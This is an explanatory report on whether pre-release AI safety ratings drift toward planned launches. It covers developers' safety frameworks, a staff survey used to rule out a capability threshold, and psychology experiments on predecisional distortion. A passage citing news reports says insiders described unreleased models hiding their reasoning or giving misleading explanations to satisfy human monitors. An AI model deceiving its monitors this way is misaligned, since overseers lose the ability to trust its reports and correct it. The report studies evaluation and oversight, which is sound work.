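# Whether pre-release safety ratings drift toward the expected release decision

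## How a safety rating feeds a release decision, and what drift means

A pre-release safety rating is a judgement, made by people or automated systems, of how dangerous a new AI model is. Executives at the company that built the model use the rating to decide whether to release it and with what protections. Raters usually know that a release is coming. If that knowledge by itself moves the rating toward the outcome the company expects, the rating has drifted, and the executives are partly basing their decision on their own plan. There is little direct evidence of this from inside AI companies, and much of the experimental work comes from other fields.

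### From test results to a release

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the order in which risk managers in older industries work. They first set criteria for how much risk is acceptable, then identify and analyse the risks, and only then compare the risks with the criteria and decide. AI developers follow a looser version of this in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous abilities they test for, what level of ability calls for action, and what the action is. That level is called a capability threshold. Once a model reaches it, the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

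OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is fairly typical and detailed enough to follow step by step. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

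Every model that the policy covers first goes through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand to signal that the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel uses what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", which includes assessing how sound the tests were. It can find that the model crossed the capability threshold, find that it did not, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful behaviour out of the model.

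If the model did cross the threshold, the panel makes a second rating, judging whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of the proposed deployment. It sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides whether to go ahead. The chief executive can also decide without the panel. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. In a May 2026 statement, OpenAI still called this policy the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each of three stages (research, internal use and external release).

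Much of the discretion is in the rule-out judgement, the finding that a model has not reached a capability threshold. A test shows what a model did under particular conditions, and someone with better tools might get it to do more, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced the same difficulty. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model keep the company's ordinary safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which required someone to judge what was sufficient. According to the procedure reproduced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, staff put the rating and the deployment advice in one report, which made "an affirmative case" that the model was far enough from the thresholds.

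In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can reduce the role of judgement if experts agree on thresholds while designing a test, clearly enough that nobody has to dispute them once the results are in. Anthropic, however, writes in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that AI is moving too fast for the company to give highly specific detail in advance about which tests will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

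The public learns the conclusion from a system card, the report of test results and safety conclusions that a developer publishes with a model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight such release documents from four developers and reads them as part of the public justification for releasing the model. The card for Claude 4 has three possible findings on whether a model crosses a capability threshold: rule out, rule in, and a zone between. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed the threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction but could not rule it out, so it put the model in the zone between and released it with the stricter protections.

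### Who rates, and what they know

Company staff do most of the rating, and they know the release plan. OpenAI's panel assesses whether safeguards suffice for "the proposed deployment", so it must know what is planned. The company's leadership also appoints the panel's members, for one-year terms. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. Sometimes the evidence is also staff opinion, as when Anthropic surveyed employees about Claude Opus 4.6. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found that it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto.

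To judge whether safeguards suffice, raters need to know who will get the model and which filters will be applied to it. They don't need to know how soon the launch is or whether the chief executive is keen on it. Raters judging only the model's capabilities need to know even less about the release plan.

Outside evaluators usually know somewhat less. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in which more than 100 external red-teamers had access to successive snapshots for several months before launch. An invitation to test an unreleased product strongly suggests that a release is coming, even if it gives no date. The outside reviewers that Anthropic plans for its periodic Risk Reports come in later. They receive a report within a week of the board getting it, and the board ordinarily gets it after the two executives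 have approved it, so these reviewers may know the decision as well as the plan. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

Ratings can also come from automated judges, which are language models that score another model's outputs. Information about the release reaches such a judge mostly through the instructions an engineer wrote or through mentions in the material being scored, so it is much easier to control than what a colleague knows.

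### The definition of drift

On a scale where higher means safer:

drift = E[rating | evidence, release expected] − E[rating | same evidence, no expectation]

E is the average over many raters, or over repeated ratings by one automated judge, and the upright bar means "given". Suppose twenty reviewers hear that a model ships next month, read its test file, and give it 63 on average. Another twenty read the same file without hearing about a release and give it 60 on average. The estimated drift is 3 points. Drift is a shift in the average, whereas a single reviewer giving 70 when colleagues give 60 is ordinary scatter, which any group of raters has.

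Drift can be negative. A rater who knows that millions of people are about to use a model may well become stricter, and the definition allows for this.

The definition counts any increase in a rating caused by the release plan as drift, even if the increase seemed reasonable to the rater. The plan may be evidence that the model is safe, since the executives who want to release it have access to all the information. But they are supposed to wait for the rating before deciding, and a rater who raises the score because of their plan is presenting their own confidence to them as a new finding.

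The second average is harder to obtain. A company normally produces only one set of ratings, from people who know the plan, so it can't calculate the difference.

### Four things that look like drift

Executives often plan a release because early results were good. If they see strong test results in March and schedule a launch for June, the June ratings will probably be good as well. Across many models, high ratings and planned launches will therefore go together even if no rater knew about the launches. The formula removes this effect by requiring the "same evidence", which a simple comparison of models with and without a launch date does not do.

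Ratings also change because new evidence arrives. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026, after preliminary tests of Astra, its next flagship model, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that, after more evidence and further evaluations, the company now believed the model met the threshold. This is what an honest update looks like, and it moved toward higher risk as the release approached. An update that favored release could be just as honest, but checking that would require knowing how someone unaware of the release plan reads the new evidence.

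A change of criterion changes the release decision that a rating leads to, but not the rating itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped its rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the new rule, OpenAI can release a model rated High if its safeguards are good enough. It may also adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

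The timing of a change to a criterion is weak evidence of why it was made. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra had come near that threshold. Without the earlier statement, that timing would look bad. Stelling and colleagues argue that unless a company publishes its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment.

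The last thing that can be mistaken for drift is justification after the decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra came out on September 3, the day of the release. Whoever writes such a document already knows the decision and may describe the findings more favourably than the raters did, even if no rating changed. Drift happens earlier, while the rater is still forming a view. The closest concept in psychology is predecisional distortion, the habit of judging new information as more favourable to the leading option than it is. Distinguishing drift from later justification requires a dated copy of the original rating.

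### What a pass before a release can show

A favourable rating followed by a release does not by itself show drift. Developers mostly release the models that passed, so released models will have good ratings whether or not ratings drift. Models with poor results wait or go back for more work. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

An unfavourable rating doesn't prove that there was no drift. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating together with its plan to release the model soon. The plan did not prevent a severe capability rating, which is some evidence against drift. But the Critical rating made the release depend on the safeguards rather than blocking it, so any pressure from the plan may have affected the safeguards' rating instead.

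An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. A developer releases every model that scores at least 60 for safety. Ratings have a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, so about two in three land within 5 points of what the evidence merits. If the evidence merits a score of m and the drift is d, then

chance of passing = Φ((m + d − 60) / 5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a model that merits 57, this gives Φ(−0.6), or 27%, without drift. With a drift of 3 points it gives Φ(0), or 50%.

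| Score the evidence merits | Chance of passing, no drift | Chance of passing, drift of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 2% | 8% |
| 57 | 27% | 50% |
| 60 | 50% | 73% |
| 63 | 73% | 88% |
| 70 | 98% | 99.5% |

The last column would be the same if the raters had not drifted and the developer had instead lowered the pass mark to 57. We therefore cannot tell from pass rates alone whether the ratings drifted or the pass mark changed.

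The table also shows that one pass is little evidence of drift. For a model that merits a rating of 70, a pass is only about 1.02 times as likely with drift as without it. For a model that merits 57, a pass is still only 1.8 times as likely, and an outsider does not know that the model merits 57.

With or without drift, a model that merits a rating of 40 almost never passes and one that merits 70 nearly always does. For a model that merits 63, drift happens to make the correct decision more likely. Drift does harm when a model merits a rating somewhat below the pass mark, because it makes a wrong pass more likely. The chance of passing rises most for a model that merits 58.5, where 3 points of drift raise it from 38% to 62%.

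Real frameworks have no such tidy scale, and Stelling and colleagues found that many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable definition. Drift still matters when a model is near a threshold. Claude Opus 4 was in that position in 2025, when Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that it had crossed one, and so was Astra in August 2026. In such cases, a small shift in how staff interpret the evidence could change which safeguards a model gets or whether it is released.

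## Three views of whether ratings drift

There is little direct evidence from inside AI companies, so people who disagree about drift argue mostly from system cards, company announcements and the history of other industries. Some critics think that staff use judgement where evidence is missing, and that this judgement leans toward launch. Developers say that ratings change because people learn more or understand the question better, and they point to models they have held back. Others care less about how anyone scores a model, because the developer has already set the dates, the scope and often the evaluator's pay. One person can hold parts of all three views.

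### Judgement fills the gap and leans toward launch

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed Anthropic's system card for that model. He thought the release was correct, but complained that Opus 4.6 had outgrown the company's tests and that opinion had replaced them, so that "the higher-ups choose to proceed based on vibes".

His main example is the capability threshold for AI research, which a model reaches if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of the automated tests for this threshold that, according to Anthropic, the tests no longer gave useful evidence for ruling it out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead. At first, 11 thought the model was unlikely to be able to replace such a researcher even after three months of work on its tools and set-up, three thought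 it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the last five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the final count, none of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher, even with the three months of work.

Mowshowitz suspects that these conversations amounted to a reminder of how important it was not to answer yes, though he has no record of what anyone said. The procedure is a worry even if the conversations were neutral, because rechecking only the alarming answers can only lower their number. If some of the 11 had misread the question in the other direction, this check would not have caught it.

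Mowshowitz also objects to the survey question. By his account, Anthropic asked whether replacement was more than 50% likely, whereas a rule-out judgement requires confidence that the model is below the threshold. Someone who put the chance at 10% would answer no, and Mowshowitz thinks 10% is enough to call for the stricter protections. If all 16 respondents had put it at 40%, the count of yes answers would still have been zero. He also wonders how many yes answers would have required the company to apply those protections. Unless that number is set in advance, the people interpreting the survey can choose it after seeing the answers.

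Some tests did give a clear result, but he complains that a model could pass a test meant to show it had crossed a threshold and still be judged below it. In one test, the model had to speed up low-level code that runs on AI chips. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental set-up, but Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold.

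Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that companies evaluating their own models have commercial reasons to deploy them, so evaluations are "scoped to confirm launch readiness rather than maximize failure discovery", and that competition shortens the time for adversarial testing. They blame incentives and organisation rather than incompetent individuals. Their paper is about harms to people of different ages, and they argue that internal red teams, mostly adult technical professionals, test for the failures they can imagine. It is easy to put off dealing with harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because they build up over months and are hard to trace to a cause.

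Williams and Scurrell assert their claim about scoping but do not measure it. The claim also concerns an earlier step than the survey does. They worry about which tests staff choose to run, while Mowshowitz worries about how staff read the results. Only a favourable reading counts as drift, because a gentler set of tests changes the evidence itself.

### Ratings change because people learn more

Anthropic's explanation of the survey is stronger than it sounds in a short summary. Several of the five respondents had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with the view that the model could replace a researcher. For example, they thought it probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or said it helped their own work very little. A careful surveyor would therefore go back and ask what they meant. On this account, the answers changed because the question became clearer,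 and they would have changed in the same way if no release had been planned.

Anthropic also acknowledged that its case was weak. It called the rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said that near-future models would probably cross the threshold. If Anthropic had wanted only a clean pass, it would have had no need to publish those statements or mention the five awkward answers.

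Another view is that no fixed test can replace judgement. A 427-fold speed-up measures only one skill. Staff who had worked with Opus 4.6 reported that it struggled to manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguity, misjudged the organisation's priorities and missed the consequences of changes that no test covered. These weaknesses bear on whether the model could do a researcher's job, but the speed-up score doesn't measure them. In a biology trial, people with access to the model did about twice as well as people without it. That result is alarming on its own, but the experts who read the resulting plans did not broadly judge any single one to be highly creative or likely to succeed. A rule based only on the doubling would have ignored this evidence.

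Critics of the rating process sometimes accept its result. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, criticised the method behind a developer's risk rating but accepted its conclusion. Mowshowitz says he basically accepts the claim that Opus 4.6 was close to the research threshold but had not quite reached it.

There is also an innocent explanation for why OpenAI rewrote its framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

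Developers also hold models back. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic would not release Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities, including finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment (models acting against their makers' intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The article also reported that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos.

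OpenAI's decision in September to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra may be the best example for this view. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns from OpenAI's own researchers. If so, the people closest to the model objected even though they knew a launch was planned.

Financial incentives also conflict, because a severe rating may hurt a company with investors but help it with governments. When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating, both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

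On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, the sources described internal models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, and Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* adds that they thought executives did not understand how severe the risks were.

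An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to strengthen security.

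According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on November 30 that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. He said no specific incident had prompted it, and he called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors did not seem to consider the delay much of a loss.

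The employees' fears, as these outlets reported them, were about what executives would decide, not about anyone softening a rating. Both sides can cite these reports. Employees who told a reporter that a model was too dangerous had evidently not been swayed by the planned launch. But they spoke anonymously, while a rater inside the company has to tell the people planning the launch, and may be less candid as a result.

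Holding a model back is also a decision, and only indirect evidence of how anyone rated the model. The developers argue that reversals like these would be rare if a planned launch strongly influenced ratings.

### The conditions matter more than the scoring

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) focus more on who controls an assessment than on how the assessor thinks. They propose that independent experts with deep access to non-public information check developers' safety and security claims. At present, they write, developers can "substantially influence the timing, scope, and publication" of any assessment that uses such information. Outside evaluators depend on the company's goodwill for access and sometimes funding.

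They see a similar problem inside the company. A developer that is competing on capability, speed and market position also decides when its own model is too risky to release. This can pressure safety teams to narrow their scope, or to sign off early to keep the launch date.

An invented example shows why someone might conclude that better scoring would do little about this. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 500 test runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

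1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

The chance of seeing at least one failure is 98% if the schedule allows 2,000 runs, but 18% if it allows only 100. With 100 runs, an honest rater who has never heard of the launch will see a clean record 82% of the time and rate the model accordingly. The release date affected the result only by limiting the evidence, so this is not drift. Testing time can be very short. Mowshowitz notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6.

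Brundage and colleagues support their case with failures in older industries. They argue that commercial pressure overrode safety concerns in the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, under a system that let the manufacturer certify too much of its own work. They use the Enron and Wirecard scandals to illustrate the risk of auditors getting most of their revenue from a few large clients. Financial auditing already had professional procedures and standardised measures when these scandals occurred, which suggests that better procedures may not be enough for AI.

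Most of their proposed remedies therefore concern auditors' independence. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and they want other ways of paying auditors explored urgently. They grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The best current work reaches the lowest level. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

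They want audits to follow a standard process, with criteria that the auditor can define and that companies can't game, and they consider an auditor's professional judgement indispensable. One could infer from their premises that changing how raters score is useless, but they don't say so. Williams and Scurrell come closer to that claim, calling self-evaluation by developers "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". They would add outside testing by automated simulation and expert red teams, followed by monitoring after release.

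Amodei accepts some of this. In his November essay he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies.

### The questions that divide them

1. Does judgement shift before anyone has committed to a decision? Critics like Mowshowitz need something like this to be true if honest staff are to lean toward launch. If people read evidence neutrally until they have made a choice, knowing about a planned release should matter much less.

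2. Does the record of AI developers show a shift? The survey of 16 staff fits a lean toward launch and also fits a badly understood question. A case in which two groups rated the same evidence, and only one knew the plan, would be much more informative. So would corrections that went against a launch, which ought to turn up sometimes if staff are only clearing up misunderstandings.

3. Do automated judges share the tendency? A language model owns no stock in the developer, so if its scores also move when it learns what they will cause, financial interest cannot be the whole explanation. An engineer can also give a judge the same transcript with and without that information, which supplies both of the averages needed to calculate drift.

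4. Which remedy works? Blinding should help if the trouble comes from knowing the plan, and fixed criteria should help if it comes from vague standards. Pre-registered scoring is aimed at people who choose an interpretation after seeing the results. Developers can object that a rigid rule would have taken the 427-fold speed-up at face value, and that hiding context from raters may hide something they need.

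5. Can any remedy work while the developer controls the conditions? Raters can score only the tests that someone had time to run. In the invented example, a blinded rater with fixed criteria and 100 runs would still miss the dangerous behaviour about four times out of five.

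## Whether judgement shifts before a decision is made

If honest staff lean toward a launch, as Mowshowitz suspects, they must be misreading evidence before anyone has made a final decision. Psychologists have looked for this error, called predecisional distortion, since the 1990s and have found it in almost every group they tested, including auditors, physicians and salespeople. None of the experiments described here involved an AI model, and most of the participants were students making hypothetical choices.

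### How the experiment works

J. Edward Russo of Cornell University and his colleagues developed the standard experiment. A participant chooses between two unfamiliar options, such as two restaurants, and learns about them one attribute at a time. One page might describe the menus at both restaurants and the next the parking. After each page the participant rates how strongly that page alone favours one restaurant or the other, says which restaurant is leading, and estimates how likely the leader is to be the final choice.

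A control group rates the same attributes without the chance to form a preference. Researchers can arrange this by giving the restaurants new names on every page, so that nobody can tell which menu and which parking belong to the same restaurant.

Suppose that 1 on the rating scale means "strongly favours A" and 9 means "strongly favours B". If r is the participant's rating of an attribute and c is the control group's average rating of it, then

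distortion = r − c if B is leading, and c − r if A is leading

A positive number means that the participant read the attribute as better for the leader than the control group did. Here is an invented participant, who has already read about the menus and prefers B:

| Attribute | Leader beforehand | Control average | Participant's rating | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | B | 5.0 | 6 | +1.0 |
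| Service | B | 4.6 | 5 | +0.4 |
| Prices | B | 3.0 | 3 | 0.0 |
| Décor | A | 5.2 | 4 | +1.2 |

The participant switched to A because of B's bad prices. The control group thought the décor slightly favoured B, but the participant then counted it in A's favour. The average distortion is 0.65 points.

This measure has the same form as drift, and the control group provides the average that an AI company normally lacks. Some researchers instead write attributes that pretest participants rate as neutral on average, then measure distortion from the middle of the scale. This is easier than using a control group, but it relies on the attributes also being neutral for the people in the main experiment.

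### Choices between two options

In *The distortion of information during decisions*, Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996) led participants to prefer one option before giving them new information, and the participants distorted that information in the option's favour. When participants started with no preference, they distorted the information in favour of whichever option they came to prefer. Both effects were larger than the better-known tendency to defend a choice after making it. A planned release is more like the first case, because staff hear about it before they have seen all the test results.

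In *Predecisional distortion of product information* (1998), the same team found that participants distorted information about two hypothetical brands even when nobody asked them to choose one. The participants had privately formed a preference, and their distortion was about twice as large as the distortion that follows a decision. In a second experiment, the information really did favour one brand, but substantial distortion remained. Strong evidence could change participants' minds, but they then began to distort information in favour of the brand they now preferred.

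Carlson and Russo (2001) found a large effect among mock jurors. It averaged 31% of the maximum possible, according to figures for several groups that Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) collected in *When deciding creates overconfidence*. An American Psychological Association press release quotes Carlson and Russo's advice that "any form of overall judgment should be delayed as long as possible", but Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, report that instructions to reserve judgement have not eliminated the effect.

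In a larger experiment with 515 students at Ohio State University, most chose between risky options in one of five settings, ranging from gambling at a state fair to picking a drug for a patient. The rest were the control group. Everyone who chose saw the same five facts about each pair of options, but the first fact strongly favoured one option for some students and the other option for others. Students distorted the later facts by an average of 0.41 points toward the option the first fact favoured, with no reliable difference between the five settings.

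That is a small effect on a 9-point scale, but it went with a large difference in choices. Students chose an option 65% of the time when the first fact favoured it and 38% when that fact favoured its rival. In his review *Predecisional Information Distortion*, DeKay (2015) writes that swings of 20 to 30 percentage points are typical. Distortion explained only part of the swing at Ohio State. Some students may have remembered the first fact better or given it more weight.

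One objection to the method is that asking people after every page which option is leading may itself push them to pick a leader. The same researchers therefore gave 223 more students a series of gambles and left out the intermediate questions for about half of them. The order of the facts still affected what those students chose, and the effect was if anything larger, though that difference could have been chance. This only partly answers the objection. Distortion can't be calculated without the ratings from those questions, so the result shows that early information still had too much influence, but not how.

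With practice over four similar decisions at Ohio State, distortion fell by about 40%, but the influence of the first fact on the final choices did not fall with it.

### A single option, yes or no

A release decision usually concerns one model, so the experiments by Bond and colleagues are a closer match. They asked 118 undergraduates to imagine that an aunt had given them $150 toward a personal digital assistant, a pocket computer of the time. The students read six descriptions of the device, four of which a pretest had shown to be neutral. Some students read about its useful software first and its price of about $200 fifth, while others read these two in the reverse order.

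Students who read about the software first rated the four neutral descriptions 6.06 out of 9 on average, while those who started with the price rated them 4.86. 48% of the first group would buy the device, compared with 22% of the second. Because the experimenters controlled the order, the students' own tastes are unlikely to explain the difference.

In another experiment, 54 undergraduates assessed scholarship candidates. Half had to award or deny the scholarship, and the other half rated the candidate's merit from 1 to 9. Distortion averaged 1.13 points among those who decided and 1.42 among those who rated, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment gave no sign that rating instead of deciding reduces distortion, which is relevant to a safety team that rates a model and leaves the release decision to executives.

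The scholarship figures are probably too high. The researchers had no control group and measured distortion from the scale's midpoint of 5. Students who had to decide and were leaning against a candidate still rated the later attributes 5.10 on average. This suggests the candidates were fairly good, in which case some of the high ratings counted as distortion were accurate. The students also formed their own first impressions, so a generous marker would have given high ratings at every stage.

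An early leaning can affect how people value even an exact sum of money. Bond and colleagues told 102 business students about a lottery with a $200 prize and a 2.5% chance of winning. Students who saw the prize first rated its value to them at 5.14 out of 9. Those who had already learned the poor odds, and had started to dislike the lottery, rated the same prize at 4.19.

### Launching a product

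Boyle and colleagues tested the effect on entrepreneurs. At meetings of entrepreneur networks in Korea and the United States, they asked participants whether they would commit to a new venture, either a laundry additive for sportswear or a coating for wooden furniture. Both ventures were hypothetical but based on real companies. After an introduction, each participant read four pages of information balanced between accepting and rejecting the venture.

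Among the 68 people in the analysis, distortion averaged 1.43 points, or just over a third of the 4 points possible. Their average confidence rose from 31 to 53 on a 100-point scale, even though the four pages gave no net reason for the increase. Participants who distorted the information more tended to gain more confidence.

Boyle and colleagues explain this as a cycle. Confidence in the leading option makes people read the next fact more favourably, and that reading makes them more confident. Suppose someone puts the odds that a product is ready at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Four neutral facts should leave those odds alone. If the person reads each one as favouring readiness by 1.5 to 1, the odds become

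3 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 15 to 1

This is a probability of 94%. Someone in this position may also stop looking for evidence too early, as Boyle and colleagues point out.

Of the 29 people who clearly and consistently accepted the venture, 27 were already leaning towards accepting it after the introduction, and hardly any of them wavered later. The 15 people who clearly rejected it changed their leaning about half the times they could have.

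These results have some weaknesses. The study had no control group, and the researchers excluded 31 of the 99 people who completed the task. Twelve of those had been completely certain after the introduction, and 15 had found the venture unrealistic and rejected it. Some people met more than one exclusion criterion. The link between distortion and confidence is only a correlation.

In *Information distortion as a source of overconfidence in managerial decisions*, Boyle and Nye (2026) used a task closer to a safety decision. They asked 142 business students to play an executive deciding whether to launch an advertisement claiming that an oat bran cereal lowers cholesterol. The evidence for the claim is doubtful, but the advertisement is ready and tests well with consumers. Students who read successive facts as increasingly favourable to one side also tended to become more confident in that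 side. The correlation was a modest 0.28, and because every student saw the facts in the same order, the order may have contributed to it.

In both experiments, the researchers asked participants how biased they thought they had been. The entrepreneurs' answers had almost no correlation with measured distortion, and the answers from the 53 business students who got the question had no correlation with how far their confidence had moved. A safety rater's sincere statement that the launch date made no difference is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

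### Why people do it

Most researchers in this area explain distortion by coherence, meaning that people try to make the evidence and their emerging conclusion fit together. Holyoak and Simon (1999) developed this idea with legal cases. Boyle and Nye describe the typical design, in which people evaluate arguments, half for each verdict, before and after reaching a verdict themselves. Their evaluations moved toward the verdict they finally chose. Later experiments added ratings partway through and found that some of this movement came before the verdict.

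DeKay represents the process as a network whose links run in both directions. A fact about an apartment affects how good the apartment seems, as it should, but how good the apartment seems also affects how good the next fact looks. Many standard models of choice include only the first link, and DeKay argues that they can't account for distortion.

The main competing theory is that people exaggerate the differences between options because a choice is easier when one is clearly better. This is plausible when someone chooses between two restaurants, but less convincing when a student rates a single scholarship candidate, because there is no other candidate to compare. Bond and colleagues therefore prefer coherence as the general explanation, although they allow that exaggerating differences may also play a part when there are several options. Their comparison between deciding and rating involved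 only 54 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

Poor memory could also cause distortion, because people may forget the details and rely on their first impression. Researchers tested this with 214 students at Wake Forest University. Distortion rose from 0.30 points to 1.08 when the earlier facts stayed on the page, apparently because students kept seeing the reasons for their early preference. However, their final choices were no more biased than those of other students. They may have reassessed the options once they could see all the facts, although the evidence for this was mixed.

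Reasonable inference from other attributes cannot explain all of the shift in participants' judgements. Someone who likes a restaurant's menu has some reason to expect good service, because good restaurants tend to be good in several ways. But DeKay describes an experiment in which two apartments had exactly the same renovated interior, and participants still counted the interior in favour of the apartment they preferred.

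Distortion also occurs without self-interest. The participants gained nothing from preferring one restaurant or apartment over another, and DeKay reports that distortion persists when experimenters pay people to be accurate. Assigning people a side increases it. In one experiment in his review, people assigned to act as prosecutor or defence counsel made different predictions about the verdict, partly because they had interpreted the same evidence differently, even though they had a financial reason to predict correctly.

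For AI companies, this means that removing a rater's shares or bonus might not remove the bias, and that ratings can drift even if no one is trying to please the chief executive.

### Whether expertise and accountability help

Experts distort information too. In the figures that Boyle and colleagues collected, the mock jurors' average distortion was 31.0% of the maximum possible, compared with 20.0% among sales representatives and only about 15% among auditors and physicians. The tasks were too different to conclude that training halves the bias. The Ohio State students had no professional training in picking gambles, yet their distortion averaged 0.41 points, or about 10% of the 4 points from the middle of the scale to either end.

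*Predecisional distortion of information by auditors and salespersons*, by Russo, Meloy and Wilks, compared the two professions. *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, describes the experiment. The researchers recruited 90 auditors from the accounting firm KPMG Peat Marwick and 76 salespeople from a drug company. Each group chose a restaurant for a business dinner, chose between two dry cleaners, and made a decision from its own work. The auditors' work decision, for example, was which of two client companies should come first.

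The auditors showed less distortion than the salespeople, but still a substantial amount, and neither group did much better on professional decisions than on ordinary ones. The researchers told some participants that they would be accountable for their decisions, much as in a supervisor's review. This reduced distortion somewhat among the salespeople but not among the auditors, who seemed to behave as if someone were always checking their work. The researchers warned that supervisors may not catch the bias, because they rarely know everything their subordinates know.

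Reviews can make judgements more biased if staff know what the reviewer thinks. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, studied auditors judging whether a client company could stay in business. Audit firms had begun reviewing work while it was still under way, so junior staff learned the partner's opinion earlier. Wilks asked whether this made them agree with the partner more often because they read the evidence differently. According to Kim, in *The impact of hierarchical distance on the level of predecisional distortion by auditors*, the auditors subconsciously leaned toward their supervisor's view when they processed the evidence.

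Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the situation of a safety team that knows about a planned release, because professional auditors were judging whether something was sound enough to pass and the preference came from someone senior. An auditor who hears the partner's opinion before rating the evidence may never form an independent view. If the auditor hears it afterwards, they may still give in to it, but their earlier rating can be compared with their final judgement.

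DeKay describes an experiment in which doctors choosing between two diagnoses treated evidence for the less likely one as weaker than it was, but hardly exaggerated the evidence for the one they favoured. The researchers thought this might be because doctors learn to rule out competing diagnoses, or because they are careful about accepting a leading one. If safety raters behave the same way, those who already believe that a model is below a capability threshold could maintain that belief by finding reasons to discount the alarming tests, without overrating the reassuring ones.

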